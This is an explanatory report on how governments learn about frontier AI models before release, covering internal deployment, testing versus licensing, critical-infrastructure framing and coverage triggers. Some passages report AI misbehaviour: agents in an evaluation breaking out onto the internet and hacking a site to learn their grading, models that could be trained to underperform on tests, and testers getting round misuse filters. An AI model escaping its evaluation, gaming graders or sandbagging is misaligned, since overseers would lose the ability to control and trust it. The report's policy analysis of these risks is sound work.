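# Government visibility into frontier AI before release, and the protection of AI as critical infrastructure

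## How frontier models are built and released, and what counts as critical infrastructure

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Only a few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each learns what its newest model can do before anyone outside the company does. Some recent models can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, a major reason governments want to learn about new models before release. Government visibility is what a government can learn about these models from notices, reports, testing or inspection. A related debate is whether governments should protect and supervise AI companies the way they do power grids and payment systems.

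### From plan to release

A model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each of its internal connections acts. Training adjusts the weights example by example until the model performs well, so engineers do not choose them by hand. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

A developer begins by planning the size of the model, the data it will use and the number of chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer knows its budget and its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations training will take. Outsiders know these figures only if the developer discloses them, and it has reasons not to. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About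 Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count early word of a new training run as sensitive business information. Even the developer cannot tell from the plan what the finished model will be able to do. One of the main reasons Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give for regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and developers can miss them. A government notified at the planning stage therefore learns that a large model is coming, but not much about how dangerous it will be.

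Developers train models in two stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a raw "base model". Post-training then refines it, and developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

From this point on, we can follow a real case, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a developer's document describing a model and its test results, reports early signs in training that the model had very strong general abilities. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model during training. It also makes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it used in some of its risk analysis. This version is the closest to what an attacker would have after removing the safeguards. Outsiders see the snapshots and the helpful-only version only if the company shares them.

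Early signs worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a new model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. An early version went into internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release, on February 24, 2026. The system card appeared six weeks later, on April 7.

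Those six weeks of internal use are the hardest part of the process for a government to see, and a rule that takes effect only at release would not cover them. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals, so a regulator cannot independently work out which internal systems exist or what they can do. The internal model may also be riskier than the one customers eventually get, because it often has fewer safeguards and may have permission to read the company's code or launch training runs. It helps to build its successors as well. Anthropic disclosed an average fourfold productivity gain among staff using Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. Internal use may last longer than six weeks. *AI Behind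 Closed Doors* (2025) cites mounting evidence that companies sometimes use systems internally for a long time before release, and suggests they may have strong reasons never to release their best future systems.

Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for cyber capabilities, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These testers learned something the public could not, though how much they learned depended on what the company let them do.

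After finding that the model could, on its own, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers, Anthropic decided against general release. It then offered the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cyber defence only, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's own safety policy did not require this restriction. Partners could now test the model themselves, while everyone else relied on what Anthropic chose to publish. In its public risk report on the model, Anthropic blacked out passages that it thought would aid misuse or reveal commercial secrets, but its internal stress-testing team received them in full.

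General release, when anyone may sign up, came only with a successor model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners can use it. So even after general release, only Anthropic and these partners can see how the model behaves without those safeguards. The developer also keeps learning about the model after release, since earlier tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use.

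### Servers and downloads

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stay on computers that the developer controls or supervises. Users reach them through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Customers never receive the weights, so the developer can record what people ask, refuse some requests, tighten the safeguards after release, or cut a customer off.

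The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and modify them. This has benefits for research and commerce, especially for people without much money. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall the model afterwards, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring.

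Visibility before release matters much more for open-weight models than for closed ones. If officials discover a problem in a closed model a month after release, the developer can still act on it, but with an open-weight model they can prevent harm only if they know about the problem before release. It is odd, then, that the American testing programme leaves out open-weight models, as the White House told major developers in August 2026 (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

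The US government does look at them later. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, assessed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai had released it in June 2026. An assessment of that kind tells defenders what attackers may now have. CAISI itself has changed names more than once. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; since autumn 2026 it has carried the name that heads NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is its parent agency.)

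### Four levels of government involvement

Governments can involve themselves in a release to very different degrees, and public argument often blurs them. In order of strength:

| Level | What the government receives | Power over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Word that a developer is training a model or is about to release one | None |
| Reporting | Information about the model or its use, such as risk assessments and test results | None |
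| Testing | Access to the model, so that officials or outside assessors can examine it | None |
| Licensing | An application, which the government may refuse | The developer may not go ahead without approval |

The important distinction is between testing and licensing. Notification, reporting and testing inform a government but give it no power to stop a release. Officials who find something alarming can warn the developer, argue with it, or hurry to repair their own networks, but they need some other law to block the release. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2023, treating registration and reporting as ways to give regulators visibility and licensing as one possible way to enforce standards.

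Under the European Union's notification rule, developers must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, a reporting rule, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a summary every quarter. Charnock and colleagues object that the law does not specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. Kwon and Casper add that the state gets summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them. A report's value depends on what the company puts into it, which is the main argument for examining the model directly.

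Testing in the United States is voluntary. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before their planned release to other "trusted partners", the organisations that get a model before the general public. Covered models are those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, decides which models qualify. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations, under voluntary agreements with developers. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, or receiving the model for security tests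 on classified networks.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and put more weight on security, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). Testers without legal power can still change a product if the company is willing to act on their findings. Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI non-public versions of the filters that screen for misuse. The government testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

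The United States has no licence for frontier models, and section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises one. Congress remains free to create one by legislation, so the provision is narrower than the ban on licensing that press accounts describe.

A government can, however, have the power to stop a model without running a licensing system, and in both the EU and the US this power is separate from the power to inspect a model. In the EU, developers do not need prior approval from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand information and access to a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement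 powers related to AI Act obligations*. The US government, also without a licensing system, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What the law means by critical infrastructure

The U.S. definition of critical infrastructure dates from October 2001, just after the September 11 attacks, and appears in title 42, section 5195c of the U.S. Code, *Critical infrastructures protection*. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual," so vital to the United States that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's security, its economic security, or the health or safety of the public.

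The test is what would happen to the country without the system or asset, regardless of who owns it, how large it is or how dangerous it is in the wrong hands. The word "virtual" means that software can qualify. But Congress set no measure of "debilitating", and that has caused trouble. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how a federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. Anyone who proposes to call AI critical infrastructure has to say which systems they mean and what would fail without them.

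Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the Department of Homeland Security in 2018. CISA coordinates federal work with the 16 sectors that the government has designated as critical infrastructure, and describes itself as the nation's cyber defence agency.

Infrastructure policy has two aims that overlap but can diverge. Protection means finding the most important assets, such as a power station the country cannot do without, and guarding them against attack or loss. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a failure or attack and to recover from it, which a power grid gains when it is arranged so that no single station matters that much. The difference showed in the Second World War, when Allied planners looked for the few factories whose destruction would cripple the Axis economies. They persistently struggled to find them, and the enemy's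 economy as a whole often absorbed even successful strikes.

The Congressional Research Service reads the 2001 definition, which stresses assets and their destruction, as reflecting a focus on protection. The same statute also contains a policy closer to resilience, that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and do as little harm as possible. AI disruptions seem hard to limit geographically, since one developer's outage could affect customers everywhere at once. For an AI company, protection would mean guarding its data centres and preventing theft of its model weights, while resilience would mean that a hospital using its model could switch to another one or do without for a week.

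### Attack tool or essential service

People often conflate the claim that AI can be used to attack critical infrastructure with the claim that AI is itself becoming infrastructure, something other services depend on.

The evidence for the attack claim is strong and includes Mythos Preview's exploits against operating systems and browsers. Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, though the report did not settle whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Executive Order 14409 is based mostly on the attack claim. Its provisions on critical infrastructure are meant to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities defend themselves, and do not designate any AI developer as infrastructure.

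Dependence is harder to establish. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, but wide use alone does not meet the statutory test, which is whether losing a system would have a debilitating impact. A better example of dependence is the NSA, parts of which temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration. The agency was experimenting with Anthropic's models at the time to test the defences of military networks. The loss did not result from an attack, so better guards at Anthropic's data centres would not have prevented it. A second supplier might have helped, and a June 2026 directive encouraged national security agencies to avoid relying on a single company. But a temporary interruption to experimental work falls far short of a debilitating impact on national security.

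The two claims also call for different policies. Governments worried about attacks will want to know a model's capabilities before release, restrict who gets it, and give defenders early access. Governments worried about dependence will want spare capacity, a choice of suppliers and plans for an outage. Open weights look worse if the concern is attacks, but they reduce dependence because a hospital that has downloaded a model keeps it even if the developer fails. The policies can also conflict. A government that fears attacks may want to shut off a dangerous model quickly, but if network defenders rely on that model, the shutdown would cause the kind of disruption that infrastructure policy is meant to prevent.

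## The case for government visibility before release, and the main objections

People who want governments to learn about frontier models before release rely on four premises, though few of them set out all four in one place:

1. Developers know far more than governments about what their models can do.
2. Some harms can follow soon after a release, and nobody can undo them.
3. Defenders need time to prepare.
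4. Legislators who lack evidence write laws that are too strict or too lax.

Anthropic's weeks of private work with Claude Mythos Preview show how much more a developer can know about its model than the government does. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes an extreme case in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. But OpenAI points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. Without that expertise, a developer may know what its model can do and still misjudge how much that would help an attacker.

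The premise about irreversible harm holds only for some harms, so it justifies early visibility for cyberattacks and biological weapons much better than for AI in general. If someone uses a model to break into a bank and steal its records, withdrawing the model afterwards does not recover them, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model at all. An article in Lawfare (2026) groups open releases with exports of computing power because officials may be unable to fix a mistake with either. By contrast, biased hiring software does its damage more slowly, and a regulator can usually act once complaints come in.

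The time defenders need depends on what they are defending. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic notes that stockpiles, surveillance systems and hardened infrastructure take years to build, and that nobody can set them up in a crisis. The 30 days the American order allows for could help a software company repair a flaw, but would not give a hospital time to replace its old computers.

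*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) predicted that companies would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking." Policymakers can do too little or too much. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the EU's AI Act failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other products run. After Mythos Preview, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for something like drug approval, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The Lawfare article treats his proposal as a sign that officials were close to overreaching. Two examples don't establish a pattern, and whether Hassett's proposal was too strict is disputed.

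### From public data to a power to block

Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of Anthropic, asked only that public agencies measure AI continuously, using published research, benchmark scores and tests of products already on sale. One of their examples was NIST's 2019 evaluation of more than a hundred facial recognition systems, which found large differences in performance between demographic groups. In a footnote, they ruled out any access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could get. Under that limit, a government would have known nothing about Mythos Preview until Anthropic announced it, because ordinary customers could not use the model.

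In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that developers register with a regulator and report to it. They worried that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and spread quickly beyond the company that first developed them, and that safeguards on a widely used model are hard to make reliable. They did not think the models of 2023 had these dangerous capabilities, but they asked regulators to assume that the next generation could, because nobody could predict when the capabilities would arise.

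Kolt and colleagues proposed that details of training runs, which are commercially sensitive, go only to government. Test results, incidents and descriptions of safeguards would also go to outside experts and other developers, but a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. They compared government's access with that of regulators in aviation, who can inspect new aircraft technology, and in finance, who get privileged access to new products. They also admitted that governments were not ready. An agency would need secure storage, technical skill, legal authority and independence, which governments would have to develop.

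The largest developers now support much of this, and in some respects go further. OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, 2026, the day Trump signed the executive order. It wants Congress to require that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency has the staff and computers to do so. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release it, and CAISI could not approve or block the release. The developer would publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants periodic outside assessments that are not tied to releases, mainly so that governments can track how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the companies.

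Anthropic goes further and wants the government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company did not ask for this earlier. In 2023 and 2024 it could foresee serious risks but not the form they would take. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Rules written then might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic backed transparency laws, expecting the evidence they produced to shape better rules later. After Mythos Preview, Amodei thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those for aviation, with mandatory tests and the power to stop models that fail.

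The framework describes several ways to structure that power. In one, an agency would review independent evaluators' reports and could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* (2026), a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, criticizes the plan to require transparency first and add binding rules later. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. At that pace, someone who expects extremely powerful AI within one or two years can hardly count on stricter rules arriving in time. The premise about badly informed laws leaves out this risk of waiting for evidence.

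### Resilience instead of inspection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should focus less on models and more on defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they made resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risk. They defend it at length in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published shortly before Trump signed the order.

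The ability to find software flaws helps both attackers and the engineers who fix the software, so the harm depends on who uses a model and how well the targets are defended. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have been finding flaws at a superhuman scale for years. These tools were free to download, and defenders had the advantage because they had deeper access to the systems being tested. Restricting a model, by contrast, burdens its maker and its honest users.

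They also think restriction would delay the spread of dangerous abilities only briefly. Nuclear controls work, at enormous expense, because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are well known, and rival states can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access through APIs, and would end up licensing releases. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat all these restrictions. Better defences for hospitals, schools and power grids, and screening of synthetic DNA orders, help wherever an attack comes from.

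Other critics similarly worry about priorities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that the effort to keep models away from bad actors may divert money and political attention from upgrading cyber infrastructure. Raul Brens Jr., one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, wants the order to be the start of a broader resilience agenda.

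Most of this argument is about controlling who may use a model, and little of it is an objection to visibility. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary evaluations before release are a fairly mild intervention and could, if done well, give defenders more time. In their 2025 essay, they make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and co-authors who disagree about AI's long-term course all supported transparency, independent audits and more capacity for the state to track AI. Resilience also requires information, because a utility that cannot fix everything at once has to know which attacks have become easier.

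In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now call for clear liability and standards for how companies are run. But if a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, a notice timed to the release comes too late.

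### Delay, users and China

Trump was first due to sign the order in May 2026, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead.

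A developer that takes part in a review releases its model later than one that does not, and its customers wait longer for the better model. The draft allowed 90 days for a review. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Reviews of that length would overlap, and CAISI might not have the staff to handle them all, so developers might have to queue for a review while their Chinese competitors would not.

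The White House shortened the period after companies pushed back, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026). The final order allows up to 30 days. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* (2026), agreed that advanced models pose cyber risks but still asked Congress to address them without losing ground to China.

Even a 30-day delay takes up a sizeable part of a lead that may last only a few months. But it does not delay research by the same amount, since the developer can keep using the model internally and training its successor. The developer loses a month of sales and feedback, and the public loses a month's use. A short lead also reduces the benefit of waiting, because defenders have only until a rival model with similar abilities appears. A waiting period is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to fix problems. Notification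 need not delay the release, because it can happen while the developer makes its own preparations.

Frazier and Rozenshtein think review is worthwhile despite its burdens, and add that having no process also causes delays. Large companies may hesitate to adopt models whose risks they cannot judge, and the White House would have to improvise after a serious attack. In June it improvised even though there had been no attack. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Users lost a product they already had, which is arguably worse than waiting for a new one.

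### Who gains from the rules

Much of the cost of audits, lawyers and reports is fixed, so a new competitor may struggle to pay what a company with billions in revenue hardly notices. Critics therefore look at who is asking for the rules. The Washington Examiner commentary *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* (2026) calls the government's action in June rushed and legally dubious, but suggests Anthropic could still benefit because the industry now wants the kind of predictable legal process Anthropic has been requesting.

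Early access can favour some companies even if compliance costs nothing. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials who help choose which trusted partners get a model first can pick winners and losers, and that those left out may be less prepared for new attacks. The Stimson Center warns that power could become concentrated in a few companies and government agencies.

Supporters respond to the complaint about compliance costs by limiting the rules to the largest developers or the most capable systems. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers that train models above a certain size and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. OpenAI wants compulsory evaluations only for the most capable systems, and says the rules should avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". Amodei repeatedly asks for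 lighter requirements for smaller companies, according to another article in Lawfare (2026).

These limits would protect start-ups, but they would do less for a challenger that exceeds them for the first time or for a developer of open-weight models. Anthropic wants tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026). A closed model can do well in such a test because of its safeguards, but users can remove the safeguards from an open one, so open models could be judged less safe. That may be fair if the model is dangerous, but it would also benefit companies that sell closed models. Their interest is a reason not to treat their support as evidence that the rules are good, though it does not refute their argument.

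### Testing what nobody can predict

Evaluators have limited time with a model. Afterwards, many people use it in ways the evaluators never thought of and connect it to tools that did not exist during the test. If nobody can identify a model's risks before people use it, a government that requires testing gets delay and false reassurance.

Supporters concede much of this. *The Closing Window* describes AI threat modelling as a young field and warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Anderljung and colleagues expected new techniques to add abilities to models after release. Kapoor and Narayanan raise the further difficulty that an attack with biological weapons requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so what a model knows is a poor guide to whether anyone could use it to carry out an attack.

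A positive test result is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than a negative result is that it is safe. Testers who get a model to break into a secure system have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model might still succeed with more time or different methods. Testing of Mythos Preview gave a positive result, which Anthropic had before deciding on release.

Anderljung and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from unpredictability. Since nobody can tell in advance which model will be dangerous, they wanted developers to assess every frontier model and reassess it when important new information turned up. This is a good defense of testing, but a weaker defense of a rule that developers may release a model only after it passes, because a pass proves so little.

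### Whether voluntary cooperation is enough

Companies have already cooperated a good deal without a law requiring it. Anthropic voluntarily held back Mythos Preview, and several developers signed agreements to let CAISI test models before release. The executive order builds on those agreements. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called the order an important step, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomed it as a way to build the institutions needed to detect, respond to and recover from AI crises. Companies may also share more when they cooperate willingly than when their lawyers are answering a legal demand.

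Britain's experience shows how fragile voluntary access is. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a model to UK AISI for the second time in a month, and that OpenAI was also expected to withhold a new model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted an American review to come first. UK AISI had worked with both companies for years but had no legal right to require them to submit their models.

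Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026) argues that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview, and that no government could have stopped a company that chose to release such a model. The second claim proved too strong, since the Commerce Department did roughly that two months later using export controls.

Cooperation in the United States has become less voluntary than the order suggests. In late June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the administration, and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

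Critics with very different politics object to this. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) that the Commerce Department "strong-armed" Anthropic into changing its safety protocols and that companies are now only nominally free to release their models. The Brennan Center (2026), a civil liberties group, called the June ban chaotic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* (2026), described "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still called it de facto licensing in October, when the administration had not published its framework and outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered.

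Sacks could fairly say he predicted this, but it fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning at least as well. They expected that, without settled rules, the government would get access through back channels, on terms set case by case. The pressure on Anthropic came through export controls, before agencies had finished designing the voluntary review.

Congress could settle the rules, but there is no agreement on what they should be. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The division does not follow party lines. Days before Trump called off the May signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's political allies urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

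### What each premise supports

Notification is easy to justify. If developers know more about their models than governments do, and giving notice takes almost no effort, governments have good reason to ask for it, if only to learn whom to contact about a model. The premise that poorly informed governments write bad laws supports fuller reports, but not necessarily before release, because a legislator drafting a bill next year can use test results published a month after launch. Only the premises that some harm is irreversible and that defences take time to prepare explain why governments need the information before release.

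Developers could send the government their own test results, so government testing needs a further justification. One possible reason is that a company may leave something out or misread it. Government specialists who know secrets about weapons or foreign hackers may also recognise a danger that the company's staff would miss, which would justify testing even if every developer were honest. But an agency that tests models needs competent staff, and its findings have to reach people who can act on them. The German Marshall Fund notes that the government will classify the results of tests under the executive order, so many defenders may never see them.

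Even if all four premises are true, licensing could still be a mistake, since a warning and a month's head start might be enough. The case for licensing also depends on the premise that officials can tell, from the evidence available before release, which models would do more harm than good even after defenders have prepared, and that they can do this better than developers. Officials who judge wrongly either deprive people of a harmless model's benefits or make a dangerous model seem safe. They might also abuse the power. The premise is most plausible for a model with a demonstrated dangerous ability, as Mythos Preview had, and least plausible for one in which testers found nothing. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed after the June ban that the United States had shown it could stop a model, but had not settled who should make that decision or what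 evidence should be enough.

Anthropic's proposal requires only a weaker form of this premise. Developers could release models by default, and the agency could step in if an evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if it found a significant risk of catastrophe. Under Hassett's proposal, the developer would have to prove that a model was safe, which nobody yet knows how to do for a general-purpose model.

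## Deciding which models and developers are covered

Any rule that requires notices, reports or tests needs a trigger that determines who must comply. Lawmakers have used a model's training compute, the size of its developer, and the abilities the finished model shows in tests. Regulators can apply the first two before a model exists, but neither measures how dangerous the model is. The third is meant to measure the danger directly, but it only works once there is a model to test.

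### Training compute

Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

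OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Scaling laws as governance clocks*. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Some newer models use only part of the network for each token, so the calculation for them includes only the parameters used per token.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times as much as GPT-3. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer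 as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made the main case for this kind of trigger. More compute has generally meant more capable models, and so more risk. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. Heim and Koessler wanted compute used only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and they advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures.

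### Size of the developer

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A California Assembly committee added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators then raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a $500 million threshold.

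The California test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which could include major investors, according to the law firm Steptoe. This makes it harder for a large company to avoid coverage by putting its AI laboratory in a separate firm. It could also cover a start-up that has few customers but one very rich backer.

SB 53 uses revenue only to sort developers that have already crossed its compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan went further and proposed that governments regulate the company itself. Much of the risk comes from how a company guards its weights, what it lets models do internally, and how it responds when staff find a problem. These practices apply to many models at once, including ones the company never releases. Rules about individual models also have to be revised whenever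 developers find a new way to make them, such as using more compute to answer questions and less for training. Financial regulators already supervise whole firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. A revenue trigger would miss a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell, even though it may be doing the most advanced work. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would tie coverage to substantial AI research spending and set duties according to a developer's size. Anthropic's proposal accepts either revenue or research spending as evidence of size.

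A company trigger catches dangerous models only if rich companies make them. The first model with a new ability usually comes from a rich company because it is expensive to make, but the copies and cheaper imitations that follow are less likely to.

### Measured capability

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 bases coverage on a model's cyber capabilities, not on compute or company size. It tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for benchmarking how well models can carry out cyber operations, and to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify. If a model is covered, its developer may voluntarily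 give the government access before release, and trusted partners may be able to use it early.

This trigger has the advantage of selecting models by capability rather than size. It covers a small model that can hack into a bank but not a huge model that can't. Secret tests are also hard to prepare for. If the questions were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, or they could leak into its training data and make the score meaningless.

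But secrecy makes the rule hard to plan around or dispute. Brianna Rosen of IAPS noted that the order leaves open which factors will decide whether a model is covered and how much the public will learn about them. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Another IAPS researcher, Theo Bearman, objected that the test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify. He also thought government testers might not keep up with the number of new models without outside evaluators. His colleague Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA to include models that companies never intend to release.

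### Whether compute still finds the frontier

A compute threshold of 10^26 can miss models that advance the frontier. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. As backslashN pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Kaplan's figure includes post-training, so the models did not fall below the threshold because Anthropic left that compute out.

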